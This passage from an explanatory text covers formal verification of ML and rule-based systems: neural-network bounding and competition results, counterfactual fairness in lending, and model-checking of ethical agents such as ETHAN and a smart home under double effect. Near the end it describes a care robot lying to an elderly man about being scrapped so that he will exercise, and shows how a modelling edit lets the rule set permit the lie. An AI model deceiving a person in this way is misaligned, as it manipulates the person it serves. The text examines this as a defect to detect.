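The main obstacle is the number of states. An application with five stages has five states, but ten applications in progress at once have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. If the applications don't affect one another, an investigator can check one and apply the answer to the rest. Otherwise, investigators often compromise by searching only sequences up to a certain length. As with loops in a program, an answer of "no" then means only that no sequence within that limit leads to the result.

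### Neural networks

A neural network can also be turned into a formula, but a very large one. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The most common type, called ReLU, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A solver may have to consider both cases for every such neuron.

A bounding method takes a range for each input, calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could produce, and passes these ranges on until it has bounds for the output. If the bounds exclude the forbidden result, no inputs within their ranges can lead to it.

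The bounds are often wider than the true range of results. For example, a tiny network might pass an income through two identical neurons and subtract one output from the other, so that the score is always zero. For incomes between 24 and 30 thousand, each neuron's output lies between 24 and 30, so the simplest calculation puts the difference between −6 and 6. If the investigator asks whether the score can exceed 5, the tool has to report "unknown". Splitting the range solves this. For incomes from 24 to 27 and from 27 to 30, the bounds shrink to between −3 and 3, and the answer for both halves is "no".

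*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) applies this idea to fairness. In its example, a network makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, the applicant's gender and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The output bounds for the full input range are inconclusive, so the tool splits the range by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the network's output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Any positive output means "hire", so both applicants in each of these 12 pairs get the same decision. This settles 40% of the pairs, and the tool then splits the rest of the range.

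*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, distinguishes complete methods, which give precise answers but scale poorly, from incomplete ones, which rely on approximation. Incomplete methods of the kind it describes allow for everything the model can do and some things it can't. They may therefore raise false alarms, but when they rule out a result, that answer is reliable. Many current tools combine the two approaches by starting with rough bounds and splitting the problem only where those bounds don't settle the question.

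Other approximations have different drawbacks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes SobolBox, an entrant that tries many inputs and estimates the range of outputs from the results. Its counterexamples are real, but it may have missed the extreme values, so its conclusion that no counterexample exists is only a well-informed guess. *Fairify*, by Biswas and Rajan (2022), sometimes simplifies the network by removing neurons that were almost never active in a simulation. A proof then applies only to the simplified network, although a developer could choose to use that network instead.

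### Why the cost grows

The number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Biswas and Rajan note that n neurons divide a query into 2ⁿ branches, or about a billion for 30 neurons. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight tips each has 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of tips, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these combinations are impossible, because no applicant can be above an income threshold in one tree and below it in another. The solver still has to exclude them, preferably in large groups.

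Wide numeric ranges make these queries harder to answer. A narrow range of incomes may lie entirely on one side of most thresholds, which rules out most branches. In a neural network, many neurons stay inactive throughout a narrow range, and a tool can remove them without changing any result in that range. Biswas and Rajan therefore divide the inputs into parts and simplify the network separately for each. But more parts mean more queries, and the number of parts multiplies with every additional input.

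### How large a model the tools can handle

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give a method for checking whether a single decision tree is robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't alter its decision. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. They note that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles of trees, so no known method is fast in every case.

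Deeper trees take much longer to check. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one method whose running time rose by a factor of 10 to 100 with each extra level of depth. It was practical for fewer than 200 trees with a depth below five. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reported robustness checks that took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data set, and the time still grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted ensembles such as XGBoost seemed easier to check than random forests, whose trees are trained independently, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees. Kumar cites a method that can handle 800 trees. A bank with a modest ensemble therefore has a good chance of getting an answer, especially if it keeps the trees shallow.

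The neural network results below come from Biswas and Rajan and from the main track of the 2026 competition. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding with splitting.

| Networks | Property | Time limit | Tool | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons | A protected attribute such as race makes no difference | 30 hours per network | Z3 alone | 1 of 25 |
| The same 25 networks | The same | 30 minutes per network | Fairify | 19 of 25 |
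| 45 networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | Ten safety norms | 116 seconds per question | α,β-CROWN | 186 of 186 |
| An image classifier with 138 million parameters | Small changes to pixels don't alter the label | 6 hours for all questions | α,β-CROWN | 18 of 18 |
| Six image classifiers trained to resist small changes | The same | 6 hours for all questions | α,β-CROWN | 38 of 60 |
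| All 467 networks in the main track | Various | 132 hours for all questions | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 of 3,373 |

Fairify did much better than the plain solver, but all 19 of its answers were violations. One violation is enough to show that a network is unfair, whereas proving it fair requires showing that every part of the input range is free of violations. For one network that predicts incomes, Fairify got through 15 of 16,000 parts in its half hour. It found violations in four, proved three fair and could not decide eight. The network is certainly unfair to someone, but we learn almost nothing about how often.

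The counterexamples can also be odd. Biswas and Rajan show one pair of people who match on 12 of 13 attributes but get different results from the network. Both are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. A solver can return any values that satisfy the formula, so an investigator who wants more typical people has to add that requirement to the scenario.

Kim and colleagues tested the same 25 networks and seven more, the largest with 10,000 hidden neurons. Their tool finished within 30 minutes on every network and found violations in all 32. It also measured the share of possible inputs it had decided, which varied widely. It left nothing undecided for the seven additional networks, including the largest, but these had only six inputs. For a network with 128 hidden neurons and 13 inputs, it proved fairness for 19% of possible people and left 81% undecided. These percentages weight every possible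 person equally, so they don't measure the share of real applicants the network treats fairly.

α,β-CROWN's total in the competition comes to 94%, made up of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions came from one set of 1,080 about small networks that classify sentences, and the winner answered all of them. On the remaining questions it settled 91%. That figure is not a forecast for any particular system either, since people who propose questions often pick ones of suitable difficulty. In the set where the winner managed 38 of 60, the proposer had deliberately included 18 that the same tool had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

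Tools have clearly improved on fixed problems. When researchers first checked the aircraft networks, some questions took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within the two-minute limit. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one of these tools, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second overall and settled 3,108 questions.

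A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about the classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and these are harder to bound tightly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The organisers check every counterexample by running the network on it, but they can refute a claimed proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. Their longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that others can check.

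Many of the competition's questions concern small changes to a single image, a much narrower scenario than "all applicants". Until a new version appeared in 2026, the competition's standard format also had no direct way to compare two runs of a network, as the norm on like cases requires. Dolcetti and colleagues add that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition.

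## Asking what would happen if circumstances were different

A possibility query can show which applicants the bank might approve, but not whether parental leave caused the bank to deny Ana a loan. To find that out, an investigator has to compare her actual application with a hypothetical one in which she took no leave, and decide what else would have been different in it.

### Three questions about one refusal

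The repaired rule still refuses Ana, because she earns less than 30 thousand and has only four of the five years of continuous employment that the second route requires. An investigator could ask three questions about this refusal.

| Question | What changes | Example | Answer for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-input query | One input, with all others fixed | Would the bank have approved her if the form had recorded her as a man? | No |
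| Causal query | One fact and everything that depends on it | Would the bank have approved her if she had not taken parental leave? | Yes |
| Smallest-change query | Whatever reverses the decision at the lowest cost | What is the least that would have to be different? | One more year of employment, or 4 thousand more income |

If women take more parental leave than men, the bank's five-year requirement excludes more women than men with otherwise similar careers. An auditor who ran only the altered-input query might miss this and report that the bank treats men and women alike, because it doesn't use sex as an input.

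Leaving a protected attribute out of a decision is sometimes called "fairness through unawareness". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the remaining inputs can carry much the same information. An investigator needs a causal query to detect this.

### Closest worlds and causal models

Statements about what would have happened if something had been different are called counterfactuals. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed an account of them in 1968, and David Lewis published a similar, influential one in 1973. As *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) summarises the idea, "If A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in all the worlds closest to ours in which A is true. For Ana, we would check whether the bank approves her in all the worlds where she took no leave and which otherwise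 resemble ours as closely as possible.

Asking what would happen if circumstances were different requires a measure of how close each alternative is to the real case. Ignatiev and colleagues count the inputs that differ, which works well for questions about altered inputs but badly for questions about parental leave. Suppose Ana's file lists her leave and four years of continuous employment. A file with no leave and four years differs from the real one in one entry, while a file with no leave and six years differs in two. Counting therefore favours the first file, in which Ana worked for six years without a break but the bank credited her with only four.

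The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to state explicitly which facts depend on which. In the version that Kusner and colleagues use, a causal model has background variables, which no observed variable causes, and one equation for each observed variable. The equation gives that variable's value in terms of the others and the background. Answering a counterfactual then takes three steps:

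1. **Infer the background.** Use the facts of the case to work out the values of the background variables.
2. **Intervene.** Replace the equation for the fact in question with its new value.
3. **Predict.** Recalculate everything else, keeping the background as it was.

For Ana, let t be the number of years since her present employment began and ℓ the years of leave she has taken. The bank subtracts leave, so

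e = t − ℓ

In her file, e = 4 and ℓ = 2, so t = 6. The investigator sets ℓ to 0 and recalculates her employment as e = 6 − 0 = 6. Her income is still 26 thousand and her debt ratio is still 35%, so she qualifies by the second route. The bank would have approved her without the leave, so it has broken the norm that parental leave must not cause anyone to be refused a loan.

In this example, the file determines the background values exactly. Often the facts only make some background values more likely than others, so the answer is a probability.

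A solver can answer the same question for everyone. If all 832,341 possible applicants in whole units had taken two years of leave, 7,572 of them would no longer have qualified for a loan. These applicants have three or four years of continuous employment, meet the other conditions of the second route, and don't qualify by the first.

### What Ana's answer assumes

The equation e = t − ℓ describes Ana's life as well as how the bank counts employment, because it assumes that she would have kept working during the two years she was on leave. If she had not taken leave but had lost her job during those years, her continuous employment might have been shorter than four years, in which case the bank would still have refused her.

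The calculation also ignores any effect of the leave on her pay and debts. The investigator can check whether this matters by using ranges instead of single values. With five or six years of employment, an income from 24 to 35 thousand and a debt ratio up to 60%, the bank approves her in every case, so the answer doesn't depend on her exact pay or debts within these ranges.

The bank could repair its rule by counting leave as employment, so that the second route requires e + ℓ ≥ 5. The query then finds no breach if leave affects only the years of employment, but it still finds one if leave also affects pay. Someone who earns 23 thousand, but would have earned 24 thousand without the leave, can lose a loan because of the leave.

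Data can rule out some causal models but can't identify the right one. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when the observations come from experiments. Suppose researchers assigned leave at random, and half the people with leave and half the people without it later got a pay rise. Leave may have made no difference to anyone. Or it may have reversed the outcome for everyone, so that each person who got a rise would have missed it if their leave assignment had been switched, and each person who missed a rise would have got one. Both explanations fit the data, because nobody can be observed both with and without leave.

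Kusner and colleagues therefore recommend treating causal models as provisional and mention methods for satisfying several competing models at once. Using these methods is like running the parental-leave query once for each version of W that the bank's staff have written.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues used Pearl's method to define a general standard of fairness. A decision is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other observed attributes, U for the background and Ŷ for the decision or prediction. The definition is

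P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every result y and every other possible value a′ of the attribute. A←a′ stands for the intervention that sets the attribute to a′. The part after the bar is the same on both sides because it describes the actual person, whose background must be inferred before anything changes.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) presents a logical system for checking this standard and gives the example of a man who has a 60% chance of getting a loan. The question is whether his chance would be the same if he were a woman. Changing only the entry for gender isn't enough to answer it, because gender influences other features both directly and indirectly.

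Altered-input and causal queries can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggression. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Using invented numbers, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, let U measure aggression, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. A driver in the group with U = 2 has X = 3.

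| Pricing rule | Price now | Change A, hold X fixed | Change A, let X follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price = X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Price = X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The rule that doesn't use race passes the altered-input query but overcharges the driver by 1 because of race. The rule that uses race fails the query, even though it charges only for aggression and is counterfactually fair. An investigator therefore can't rely on altered-input queries to enforce a norm about causes.

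Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the protected attribute doesn't influence. That may leave a bank with few facts to use. If sex influences parental leave, it also influences years of continuous employment, and it may influence income too. The bank could still use such facts if it cancelled out the influence of sex on them, as the second pricing rule does.

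Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The typical error was 0.873 with race and sex included and 0.894 without them. Two counterfactually fair versions had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because they believe the first-year grades are themselves biased by race and sex.

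They also used their causal model to generate data for the same students with a different race or sex. Both ordinary predictors gave different results when race changed, but their results hardly changed with sex because the causal model contained only a weak link between sex and the scores. The test depends on the causal model being correct, so it can't reveal unfairness that the model leaves out.

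### Whether sex or race can be changed on its own

Asking whether Ana would have got the loan as a man is harder than asking about her leave. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such questions rest on a mistake about what sex is.

Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal model has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and arrows from both to admission. To separate the effects, researchers must assume modularity, meaning that they can change one of these links without changing the others.

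Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this makes sense for sex. In their view, that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, rather than a result of some separate trait. They compare sex to being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is. They don't cause someone to be Catholic, and being Catholic doesn't cause them in the way a thrown rock breaks a window. If every Catholic switched to Saturday services at a temple, a model that treated "Catholic" as unchanged would no longer describe the same religion.

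They add that discrimination is a special kind of wrong only because of these social meanings. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but doesn't commit this kind of wrong, because earlobes don't affect people's standing in society. A model that isolates sex from its social meaning therefore removes what makes sex discrimination objectionable. They suggest diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which treatment of it is unfair.

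Kusner and colleagues had already replied to doubts of this kind. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Experiments already make some of these changes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to CVs. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

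Other researchers have proposed treating the perception of race, or signals of race such as names, as the cause. Mossé and colleagues object that if race is socially constructed, the perception of someone's race is also bound up with the perception of their name and education, so the same difficulty returns. Their solution uses two causal models at different levels of detail. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing the object from red to blue also changes its shade, but this isn't a problem if the shades are in one model and the broad colours in another. Similarly, race can be in one model and the attributes that make it up in another, with a stated rule connecting them. Modularity then has to hold only within each model.

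*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep every equation and trace a change back to different background conditions. For Ana, the investigator would ask what could have led her not to take leave. Perhaps her partner took it instead, or she had no child, in which case her debts might also be different.

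None of these replies settles what else should change when we imagine someone as a different sex. Mossé and colleagues discuss *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority found sex discrimination, because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenters answered that it would still have fired a woman who was attracted to women. Both sides imagined the employee as a woman but disagreed about whether to hold his sexual orientation fixed. Mossé and colleagues regard this as partly a moral question, which a causal model can make explicit but not resolve.

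Ana's case has the same structure. The bank would have refused her if she had been a man who took two years of leave, but approved her if she had been a man who, like many fathers, took none. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) favours the second comparison, arguing that when a protected attribute is a social construct, the attributes it influences should change with it. A norm about sex therefore needs to specify which comparison to use. The norm about parental leave is easier to check because leave is an event in Ana's life, and the investigator can imagine that she took none without first deciding what it means to be a woman.

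### The smallest change that would reverse the result

A smallest-change query starts from the result, like the software that shows loan applicants how to become eligible. The units determine whether Ana's extra year of employment or her extra 4 thousand of income is the smaller change. In raw numbers, the extra year is smaller, because 1 is less than 4. As a share of each input's range, the extra income is smaller, at 4/200, or 2%, compared with 1/40, or 2.5%, for the extra year.

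The answer "five years of continuous employment" wouldn't mention that Ana has only four because of her leave. Some researchers call this kind of explanation fair if it doesn't refer to protected attributes. This one would count as fair, although the decision it explains breaks the norm on parental leave.

### Properties that no method can combine

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine properties, or axioms, that can be required of methods that explain how a decision could have been different. An explanation is a set of input values, such as "income 30 thousand".

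| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case already has |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by all cases with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | If exactly the listed values change, the decision changes, whatever the new values are |
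| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case doesn't have |
| Strong validity | Every case with the listed values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into this case changes its decision |

Their impossibility theorem lists seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy for all models and cases. Success belongs to all seven. It can't be combined with any of the following:

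- Non-triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical validity
- Novelty and Strong validity
- Feasibility and Weak validity
- Non-triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The last of these means that the bank can't print one leaflet telling all refused applicants what they would need to change. "An income of 30 thousand" wouldn't help applicants who already have that income but have too much debt, and any other value would also be wrong for some applicants.

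Success appears in every set because a method that never returns anything can't break the other rules. An investigator who insists on strong guarantees must therefore accept that some cases will get no explanation.

Amgoud and Cooper also show that the axioms lead to five types of explanation. Applied to Ana's refusal, they give these results:

| Type | What it gives | Always exists? | For Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
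| Global necessary | Values without which nobody gets this decision | No | None |
| Local necessary | Values of hers whose change, to anything else, reverses the decision | No | None |
| Global sufficient | Values with which nobody gets this decision | Yes | Income 30, debt ratio 35 |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | The same, using only values new to her | No | Income 30, debt ratio 36 |
| Local sufficient, credulous | New values that reverse the decision in her case | Yes | Income 30, or employment 5 |

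Ana has no necessary reasons because her figures could also change for the worse. A lower income, for example, wouldn't get her the loan. The sceptical explanation is also odd in that it changes her debt ratio from 35 to 36 only because it has to use new values, although 35 would do just as well.

Nearly all existing tools produce the credulous type, according to Amgoud and Cooper. Such an answer covers only one altered version of one case. "Employment 5" gets Ana the loan, but it wouldn't help an applicant who earns 20 thousand, so an investigator can't use it as evidence that the bank approves people with five years of employment. Showing that would take a necessity query.

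### How hard the search is

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how hard it is to find the smallest change. For some models, it can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For others, the problem is NP-complete, as is checking the robustness of a tree ensemble, or NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

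| Model | Finding one smallest change |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Perceptron (a weighted sum with a cut-off) | Polynomial time |
| Monotonic model (raising an input never lowers the result) | Polynomial time |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier with yes-or-no inputs | NP-complete |
| ReLU neural network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees whose outputs are added up | NP-hard |

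The bank's rule is among the easy ones because it is monotonic once debt is counted in reverse. More income, longer employment or less debt never turns an approval into a refusal. Extra requirements can make an easy problem hard. For a perceptron, the search becomes NP-complete if the altered case must also be plausible, with plausibility measured by a neural network.

Approximation doesn't necessarily help. Artelt and colleagues considered a common version of the problem, in which a program minimises the distance between the new output and the requested one, plus the size of the change to the input multiplied by a chosen weight. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, additive tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs, they proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^{p(n)} of the best possible unless P = NP, which most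 computer scientists doubt. Here n is the size of the model and p(n) is any polynomial, such as n².

These theorems concern the worst case, and Artelt and colleagues stress that faster methods without guarantees may still be useful. They also note that continuous inputs remain largely unexplored and that nobody has published hardness results for causal counterfactual explanations.

For someone checking a norm, testing a particular change is easier than searching for one. To find out what would happen to Ana without her leave, an investigator only has to recalculate her inputs and run the rule once. Amgoud and Cooper's results show a similar contrast for models written as logical formulas with yes-or-no inputs. Checking that a proposed change works takes time proportional to the number of inputs, but checking that no smaller change works is co-NP-complete, about as hard as proving that a formula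 has no counterexample.

Checking whether a system follows a norm rarely requires finding the smallest change that would alter a decision. To check that applicants with similar incomes get the same answer, an investigator only needs to ask whether some small difference in income can reverse a decision, which is an ordinary possibility query.

### Explanations that cover a range of cases

Ignatiev and colleagues offer a compromise between a single altered case and the full set of closest worlds. In each explanation, they specify which inputs change, which keep their present values, and which could take any value without affecting the new result. For example, the bank would approve Ana if her income were 30 thousand and her debt ratio stayed at 35%, however long she had worked. This explanation covers 41 possible applications, one for each length of employment from 0 to 40 years.

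To find such an explanation, a program first looks for a set of inputs that can reverse the decision when changed, and drops any that aren't needed. This also yields a concrete altered case with the new decision. The program then frees the remaining inputs one at a time, leaving each one free if the new decision holds for all its values. Each solver query may be hard, but Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and that the result is always a valid explanation.

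The method was tested on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. With XGBoost tree ensembles, it took 2.1 seconds on average and always finished. Listing all the closest worlds, as Lewis's account would require, did not finish within five minutes in 428 cases. One of the completed lists contained 17,697 worlds. On small neural networks, the new method took 0.3 seconds on average.

The explanations usually changed only one or two inputs. On average, 58% of inputs could take any value for the tree ensembles and 17% for the neural networks. About a fifth of the neural networks' explanations covered only the single altered case. These networks had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, so the times are weak evidence of how long larger networks would take.

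The guarantee applies to the model's inputs, which the method treats as varying independently, but a person may not be able to change one without affecting another. To apply such a search to the norm on parental leave, the investigator would have to add leave and the equation e = t − ℓ to the model, and allow only leave to change.

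## Testing an ethical rule set with scenarios

The bank's rule contains no ethical terms, so an investigator has to supply the norms. Some experimental robots and software agents have their own ethical rules, such as a ranking of harms or a principle from moral philosophy, and apply them whenever they choose an action. Anyone can read these rules, but working out their consequences is harder.

It is also harder to know what to ask, because "do the right thing" isn't a formula. Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property that people can write down. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always picks the option the theory ranks as least bad. The second is that the developers gave it the right rules. To test the second, they describe a scenario, decide what ought to happen in it, and check whether the system does that. Engineers would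 call the first check verification, while the second is closer to validation.

### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

A robot shares a space with a person and some dangerous objects. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept them. A simulator predicts how each suggestion would turn out, and a component called a governor picks one. The governor ranks the suggestions by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the laws have obvious shortcomings and treat them as a test case.

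To check the governor, the researchers disconnected it from the planner and the simulator and supplied the rankings themselves. Under each law, one task can be better than another, worse or equally good. Three laws therefore give 3³ = 27 combinations for two tasks, and 3⁹ = 19,683 for three tasks, which form three pairs. A model checker searched all of these combinations. Whenever the governor picked a task that broke the third law, for example, every alternative broke the first or the second.

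This check didn't require anyone to decide what the robot should do in any particular situation, so it can't show that the laws are good. A governor that ranked the robot's safety above the person's could pass an equivalent check if it followed that ranking.

### An aircraft that has to land

Both kinds of property apply to ETHAN, a program that chooses plans for an uncrewed aircraft in exceptional circumstances (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*). A planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and ETHAN compares the labels using a ranking of those principles. In an emergency landing, harming people ranks as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

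*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides by Dennis, gives the rule for comparing two plans. Violations that both plans share cancel out. The worse plan is the one with the most serious remaining violation. If the plans tie on that, the one with more violations is worse.

The researchers checked that ETHAN applies this rule correctly by giving it anonymous plans with every combination of violations and confirming that it always chose the least unethical plan. They checked the ranking by varying which of four specific landing sites were available.

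| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The model checker confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. With four sites and at least one available, there are 15 combinations of available sites, few enough to work through by hand. The aircraft uses the empty field in the eight combinations that include it, and lands among people only when no other site is available. In two combinations, the best sites are the road and the field with power lines, which the ranking treats as equal. Someone who approved the ranking might well prefer one of them, and would learn from this scenario that the policy doesn't include that preference.

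The proof that ETHAN picks the most ethical plan holds only "to the best of its beliefs". If the aircraft wrongly believes that a field is empty, it can land among people without violating the proven property.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The fault in Dennis and Fisher's smart home came from combining a simple description of a house with the principle of double effect. This principle, rooted in Catholic theology, allows a bad effect as a side effect of pursuing something good, but not as the aim or the means. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, express it as five conditions that a program can check. The smart home uses a version of their software called Juno.

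The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Five mechanisms describe what follows, where := means "is true exactly when":

- lights on := the house turns on the lights
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
- danger := fire
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The published example lists no other utilities, so the rest are zero here. The example also gives each action an intended consequence. For an evacuation attempt, it is that people leave, and for turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on.

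In this model, one thing causes another if both are true and the second would be false without the first. An investigator tests this with an intervention, as in Pearl's method. If the investigator switches the lights off in the model at night, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a cause of people's safety at night, but not by day, when people can see without them.

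An investigator can ask the model whether the house evacuates if there is a fire during the day, and whether it does if the fire is at night. The table shows whether the most promising option in each case meets the five conditions, where u stands for utility.

| Condition | Formula | By day: evacuate | At night: lights on and evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | u(action) ≥ 0 | Met | Met |
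| 2. Nothing bad is intended | u ≥ 0 for every intended consequence | Met | Broken: lights on, −1 |
| 3. Something good is intended | u > 0 for some intended consequence | Broken: leaving, 0 | Broken: leaving, 0; lights on, −1 |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | If x causes y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0 | Met | Broken: lights on causes safety |
| 5. The good outweighs the bad | Total utility > 0 | Met: 10 | Met: 9 |

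Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4, which they say they hadn't fully grasped when they wrote the model. Turning on the lights has negative utility and is a means to the rescue, so the principle forbids the rescue. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because conditions 2 and 3 also fail at night. In the model, the house intends people to leave, which has no value, but doesn't intend them to be safe, so condition 3 forbids evacuation even by day. The other options are also forbidden. For example, evacuating without the lights at night gets nobody out and has a total utility of zero. Since no action is permissible, Juno does nothing.

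The published example is a simplified version of the model that Dennis and Fisher ran, so the additional failures may not have occurred in the original model. They still matter to anyone who wants to repair the example.

### Testing the repair

Juno's developers couldn't agree on how to fix the house scenario. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a consequence of having the lights on. This adds the mechanism "electricity used := lights on" to the model and moves the −1 from the lights to the electricity. Using electricity doesn't cause anything else in the model, so the use of resources is no longer a means to the rescue.

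This repair fixes conditions 2 and 4 but not condition 3. We can fix condition 3 by changing the intentions so that both actions aim at people's safety. The next table shows which conditions each version breaks.

| Version of the model | Fire by day | Fire at night |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cost moved to electricity | 3 | 3 |
| Both actions aim at safety | None | 4 |
| Both changes | None | None |

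The third version behaves as Dennis and Fisher describe, and condition 4 is the only obstacle at night. With both changes, the house evacuates in every fire. At night, its only permissible option is to turn on the lights and evacuate. By day, it may evacuate with or without turning on the lights.

Both changes have a precedent. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, describe a smart home with safety as its goal and a cost of −1 for electricity. They proved that the agent evacuates in a fire, using the formula

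□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

where B means that the agent believes something and D that it has attempted an action. They report this proof for an agent with a utilitarian reasoner, which maximises total utility, and for one with a Kantian reasoner, which refuses to use a person merely as a means. They don't report it for double effect. The formula also needs care, because D(evacuate) is true as soon as the agent makes an attempt. In the later model, an attempt in the dark gets nobody out but would still satisfy the formula. A query about whether people end up safe would detect the failure.

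If there is no fire, the repaired house is still allowed to evacuate people by day, because all five conditions hold. Tests with only fires would not have revealed this. Condition 5 adds up everything good that is true, including the safety people already had, so a pointless evacuation scores 10. In Lindner and colleagues' version, condition 5 counts only what the action causes, so the evacuation scores zero and is not allowed.

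The repair has another weakness. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that wants Mr Smith, an elderly man, to exercise. It tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief has a utility of −1 and leads to better health, worth +5, so condition 4 forbids the lie. But suppose a developer makes the same edit that permitted the family's rescue, moving the −1 from the false belief to a new consequence of it, "Mr Smith's trust is misplaced", which causes nothing further. All five conditions now hold and the robot may lie.

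The verdict on the lights depends on how the modeller divides up a single event. Electricity use could be treated as a side effect of the light, which would justify the edit for the lights but not for the lie. But a lamp shines because it uses electricity, so it is just as reasonable to put electricity before light in the chain, and the principle would then forbid the evacuation again. A developer who makes such a repair should therefore rerun scenarios in which the principle is supposed to forbid something, as well as the one that prompted the change.

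### Why approval of the rules is not enough

Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to the view that a system needs no further check if it follows explicit ethical rules that the people affected have read and approved. Supporters of such rules consider the system correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher didn't test how many readers would notice the fault, but they missed it themselves even though they had written the model.

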